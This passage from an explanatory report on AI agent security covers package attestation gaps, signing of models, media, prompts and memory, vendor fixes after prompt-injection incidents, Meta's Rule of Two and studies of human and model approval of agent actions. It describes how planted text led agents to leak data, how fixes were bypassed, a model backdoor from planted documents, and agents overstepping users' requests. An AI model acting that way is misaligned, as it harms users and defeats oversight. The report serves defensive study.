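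npm's installer did not check. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes verification as a separate command for use after installation, and Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, warns its developers that any install scripts have already run by then. npm's guide says the command reports an error when attestations are missing. Yet in Ledger's sample output, it verifies registry signatures for 1,267 packages and attestations for only 74, with no complaint about the other 1,193. Cline's bad release would probably have passed unnoticed among them.

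The alternative installer pnpm has a setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence than earlier ones, as pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains, but users have to turn it on. It would have blocked version 2.3.0 if Likhith is right about the earlier releases. Stronger evidence on nightly versions alone would not have triggered the block, because pnpm ignores them when it checks a stable release. No installer is reported to have refused version 2.3.0 over the missing attestation. StepSecurity's monitoring service detected the missing attestation 14 minutes after publication, but people kept downloading the release for hours. A guard made by the security company SafeDep also flagged the package, because of its install script.

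#### What a rule about missing attestations would catch

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of pnpm's rule. The rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures. A maintainer had published the fix by hand, and the rule could not distinguish a manual upload from one made with a stolen token.

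The rule can flag a release only if an earlier release of the package had evidence. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, 17.5% had an earlier release with an attestation or a trusted publisher. In a reconstruction of 12 incidents, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have avoided 15 of those flags by adding their own evidence, because the rule checks the kind of evidence but not the repository named in it.

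Refusing every release less than a day old would have worked better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41, as well as Cline's, which lasted about eight hours.

#### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. All had valid attestations naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used build-security standard, the attackers opened a pull request whose code ran with TanStack's privileges and planted files in a shared cache. When the release job loaded those files, they took the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The route resembles the one into Cline's nightly job but did not involve a language model.

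Attestations from npm reach SLSA's Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record, though some reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing key, and a build service that met these requirements would have stopped this attack. The attestations correctly identified where the build ran, but the build was running the attacker's code.

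Both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, which was another sign that something was wrong. An alert for this would have caught the problem within minutes, according to SLSA, but TanStack heard about it from outside researchers (InfoQ, 2026). The companies affected included Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software.

On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add code without review, and Red Hat's own build system then published at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that these packages also had valid attestations. Such cases are a minority but no longer unusual. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

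Attestations do prevent some attacks. An impostor who publishes a package under a similar name cannot obtain an attestation that names the real project's repository. Attestations also help investigators. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they let responders audit the malicious activity after attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in 2024.

An independent rebuild can test whether a package matches its public source code, which a signature cannot. Solarin and colleagues tried this on 34,005 packages. Of the rebuilds that finished, roughly 53% to 87% matched the published package, depending on the registry. The main obstacle was identifying the right source version. A clean rebuild would have exposed the TanStack packages, because the malicious code came from the cache. But it would reproduce a hostile code comment that a maintainer had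 merged.

### Signed models

A large model is a collection of files that may total hundreds of gigabytes. Model-signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then repeat the hashing and find any file that has been changed, added or removed. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, with support for Sigstore, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue at about the same time.

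A model's signature protects it from tampering between its developer and its user. It does not protect against harmful text in the training data, because the developer computes the signed hashes after training. A model with a backdoor from 250 planted documents would still have a valid signature. A signed list of the training files would let an investigator confirm which data the developer used, but it would not identify the harmful documents.

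### Content Credentials for pictures and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed records in media files. A camera or editing program creates a record of how it made or changed a picture, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record. Leica and Sony sell cameras that can do this, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach a record to every photo taken with their camera app. OpenAI attaches records to images and videos from its models.

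The signed record usually sits in the file's metadata, which many websites discard when they compress an upload, and a screenshot never includes it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers, in the video's description, that it was not real footage. Because so many genuine pictures lack a record, an AI system can infer almost nothing from its absence.

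A valid record can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user showed that the Z6III camera could sign an image it had not taken. The user combined an unsigned image with a new shot in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Even with a camera without this flaw, a signature proves only that the camera took the picture. The camera will sign a photograph of a poster with a false claim on it, and a model that reads the poster may repeat the claim.

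### Signed prompts, tool descriptions and memory entries

Several researchers have proposed marking an agent's genuine instructions so that planted ones stand out. In *Signed-Prompt* (2024), Xuchen Suo had software replace authorised users' sensitive commands, such as "delete", with unusual strings of letters, and adapted the model to act only on those strings. Suo reported substantial resistance to injection in small tests. Despite the paper's name, the string works like a shared password rather than a digital signature, because anyone who learns it can use it. The scheme also relies on the model itself to reject commands that lack the string.

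A cryptographic signature on the user's request would let ordinary software confirm that nobody altered it on the way. If the context also contains a stranger's email, though, the signature does not stop the model from obeying that email. Preventing this would require software to check each action the model proposes against the signed request, using information-flow rules or permissions.

Signing is a better fit for tool descriptions. An agent reads a short description of each tool before deciding how to use it, and an MCP server can change that description after the user has approved it. In 2025 Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed ETDI, a scheme in which the provider signs a numbered version of each description and any change requires new approval. This would catch a description swapped after approval, but not one that was malicious from the start. There seems to be little published testing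 of how well signed descriptions protect working agents.

If software outside the model signs each note in an agent's memory when it is saved, an intruder who edits the memory file directly will break the signature. Signing does not stop the agent from saving a false address that an attacker sends by email. The software should sign the note's source and date together with its text. Otherwise an intruder could change the note's label from "outside email" to "user" without breaking the signature.

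### Known publishers and anonymous contributors

Signatures work best when a recipient deals repeatedly with a few publishers and knows in advance what each may do. A payment company could sign its technical documentation, and a developer could configure a coding agent to accept that company's key for instructions about the company's service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that such signed documentation might justify less restrictive labels, provided a policy authorises the exception and the agent's actions are still subject to the usual checks.

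A stranger's signature proves much less. If a first-time wiki editor signs an edit with a new key, readers learn only that someone holds that key. Signing later edits with the same key shows that they came from the same key holder, which Wikipedia's account system already does. Anyone can generate a thousand keys in seconds, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed. Tying each key to a legal identity would make it harder for one person to pose as many, but would also exclude people who have good reasons to report a bug or correct an article anonymously.

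Website owners could sign their pages instead. A shop's signature would then cover its customers' reviews as well as its own prices, unless the shop signed each part separately.

### What survives when a model rewrites the text

A page's signature can't verify a passage cut from it for retrieval, because the passage has a different hash from the page. Publishers can solve this with a *Merkle tree*. The publisher hashes each passage, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, then signs that hash. To verify one of $n$ passages, the recipient needs about $\log_2 n$ other hashes, or ten for a page of 1,024 passages. The check proves that the passage appeared on the signed page, but it doesn't reveal the surrounding text, which may have said the passage was false.

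A publisher's signature cannot verify a paraphrase. A model that summarises or translates a signed page produces new bytes, which the signature does not match even if the new text is faithful to the original. The software can keep the signed original and link to it from the new text, so that a reader can compare the two.

The assistant's software could also sign the summary, along with the hashes of everything the model was given. This would prove which system wrote the summary and which sources it had, and prevent anyone from altering that record undetected. It would not prove that the summary is accurate. If the model drops the word "not" from a manufacturer's signed safety warning, the signature on the summary will still be valid.

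## Limiting what the reader can do: the fixes vendors chose

Researchers reported attacks involving sales forms, tickets and code projects, and vendors mostly responded by reducing what an agent could do after reading the text. This was simpler than tracking, labelling or signing data, but it left the origin of the text unknown.

These fixes are of three types. *Cutting rights* stops the agent from reading or changing something. *Cutting an outward channel* removes a way for it to send data to where an outsider can see it. *Asking a person* makes an action wait for someone's approval. All three apply to a colleague's request as much as to a stranger's, because the software doesn't track whose words led to the action. That makes them quick to build, but honest users lose the same features as attackers.

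### What each vendor changed

| Incident | Fix | Type | Later bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Salesforce enforced its list of trusted URLs | Cutting an outward channel | Researchers sent the data by email instead |
| Second Agentforce leak, 2026 | Salesforce required confirmation before agents send email | Asking a person | None reported |
| Supabase ticket, 2025 | Settings for read-only access, a single project or fewer tools | Cutting rights | None reported, though Supabase says the risk remains |
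| Cline, 2026 | Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and replaced credentials | Cutting rights | None, but one stolen token still worked |
| Comment and Control, Anthropic | Anthropic disallowed one command | Cutting rights | Still possible in principle, according to Guan |
| Comment and Control, Google | Google added warnings to the system prompt | None of the three | Not tested, but the agent has the same tools |
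| Comment and Control, GitHub | None reported | None | Not applicable |
| GitLost, 2026 | GitHub limited agents in public repositories to public data | Cutting rights | None reported |

Salesforce began enforcing its list on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). The company's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection". The list was never meant to stop the model from following instructions in a form, and it did not cover email. When Capsule Security showed that attackers could also use email, Salesforce called that route "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional approval step, CSO Online reports. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, but Salesforce then made approval the default for email, according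 to Claw Times.

Reports conflict on whether Microsoft's January 2026 patch fixed the similar flaw in Copilot Studio. Claw Times writes that data could still get out after the patch. CSO Online describes data leaving after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the activity, but doesn't say that this happened on a patched system, so a bypass of the patch is unconfirmed.

Read-only access would have stopped the published Supabase attack, because the agent could not have written the keys into the ticket. But the agent could still have read them, and might have leaked them through a second connected tool, such as a browser. Supabase therefore advises developers never to connect agents to live data, and to use a development database or anonymised records instead. It also admits that many of its customers have no separate development database. A developer who follows the advice can't ask the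 agent for today's support tickets, the request that started the attack.

Cline went furthest by removing the agent. It also stopped its release jobs from using the shared cache, and SafeDep reports that Cline moved npm publishing away from long-lived tokens. Khan had suggested keeping the agent but limiting it to reading files and using the few GitHub commands that sorting requires.

Guan similarly told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked a command used in the attack on its security reviewer, when it could have allowed only the few tools a reviewer needs. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but Microsoft soon found a comparable gap in a related product, Anthropic's Claude Code action. The action ran commands in an isolated environment without the project's secrets, but its tool for reading files ran outside that environment and could reach them. Anthropic blocked access to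 the sensitive files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report. Unlike blocking known routes one at a time, a short list of permitted tools also excludes routes that nobody has thought of.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these limits into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- exposure to untrustworthy input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
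- the ability to change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage other than data theft.

An agent that answers customers' tickets unaided has all three. Removing each in turn gives three different products:

| Removed | How the agent works | Useful feature lost | What a hostile ticket can still do |
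|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Handles requests from staff only | Answering customers | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answers from public help pages | Telling a customer where her parcel is | Distort the reply |
| Changes and outside communication | Drafts replies and refunds for an employee to approve | Answering when no employee is free | Mislead the employee through the draft |

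The last version also has to block outside images, the channel that ForcedLeak used.

A narrower limit would preserve more of the product's functions. Ordinary software could take the customer's account number from her login and let the agent open only her records. A strict reading of Meta's rule still counts those records as private, but the customer who wrote the ticket could have seen them anyway. This limit works only if the software can reliably identify the text's origin by which customer logged in.

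Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. The ticket agent could first read the ticket and search the web, then permanently lose its outward channels before opening the customer's record.

Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for AI workflows on GitHub, where it can be hard to tell which powers an agent has. For example, a maintainer might have judged that Cline's issue-sorting job had no access to a sensitive system, because it could reach the publishing credentials only through a shared cache.

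### How well people check

Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three powers, but Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, though that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

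In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers at work because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline is consistent with fatigue.

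Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

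#### Better prompts

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the full invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, with one of four prompt designs:

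| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

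Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

Even with the plainest prompt, people here refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than in Anthropic's test. The volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and they saw only 12, half of them unsafe. A developer who meets one unsafe request among hundreds would probably do worse with any of these designs. A hundred decisions at 33 seconds each would also take 55 minutes.

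#### Rules set in advance

Asking people to set rules beforehand reduces the number of prompts, but it made protection worse in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study's 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved every action individually.

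The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then usually approved the agent's requests. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The agent in this study overstepped without any attacker's involvement, so the result shows how people use such rules rather than how well the rules protect against planted text.

#### Replacing the person with a model

Anthropic has largely stopped relying on routine approval prompts. Since August 2026, a second model has reviewed Claude Code's actions by default on most individual and team plans. In the test with paid testers, this model blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers' own refusals would have caught only six more. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the second model missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened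 it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended sessions, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too wide to dismiss on that basis. The automatic reviewer is still a model making a judgement, so it can't provide the certainty of withholding a permission from the agent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for permission constantly or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that its permissions covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals, which were more varied, but none fully combined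 little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

### Google's layers and OpenAI's restricted mode

Google combines limits with training and detection. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that require user confirmation, clean up URLs and restrict how an agent may combine tools. Classifiers look for attacks, other models receive instructions on how to handle them, and Google trains Gemini to ignore commands in the data it reads.

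Engineers can change some layers faster than others. The fixed rules sit in a central policy engine, so editing a configuration file can block a newly discovered attack, while classifiers and models need new data and retraining. To test a new defence, Google creates variants of each known attack and runs them against products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the defence. This method is sound, but Google has not published the resulting success rates. Gavish reports a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, but this figure describes Google's preparation and doesn't show how safe its customers are.

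OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry a user's data to an attacker's site. The mode also limits or disables Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads, images in answers and live connections to other services. Company administrators can choose which apps and actions stay available, but each one they keep may let data out.

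Lockdown Mode launched for organisations in February 2026 and reached personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users do not need it and that it is intended for people such as executives and security teams. Other users get an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, which helps only if they read it and understand the danger. OpenAI gives no figures on how many people use the mode or how many attacks it has stopped.

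### What the limits cannot cap

The main objection to all these fixes is that they don't make an agent's answers more reliable. An assistant that reads a false kettle guarantee in a stored copy of a page will repeat it just as it would from the live page. A recommendation planted in an assistant's memory can take effect without the assistant doing anything forbidden. Meta states that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. Human approval helps only if the person can recognise the falsehood.

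The objection also applies to training data that shifts a model's opinions, but less to a planted trigger that makes an agent download and run a program. With such a trigger, the context may contain no hostile text for a label or scanner to catch, but an agent that isn't allowed to run downloaded programs still can't do the damage. The Rule of Two could miss this case. An agent that reads only its own company's files seems to have no untrustworthy input, so the rule would allow it both of the other powers.

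Defenders can reply that these limits cap the worst losses with little effort. Suppose a shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to £50 each and £1,000 a day in total. The agent cannot pay out more than £1,000 in a day, however many hostile or dishonest tickets arrive. The shop doesn't have to detect planted instructions or work out whether each parcel really arrived broken. But customers with larger claims have to wait for an employee, as does everyone once the daily limit is reached.

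The cap works because the money passes through a tool the shop controls. It doesn't limit the loss from a false answer, which depends on what the person who reads the answer does next.
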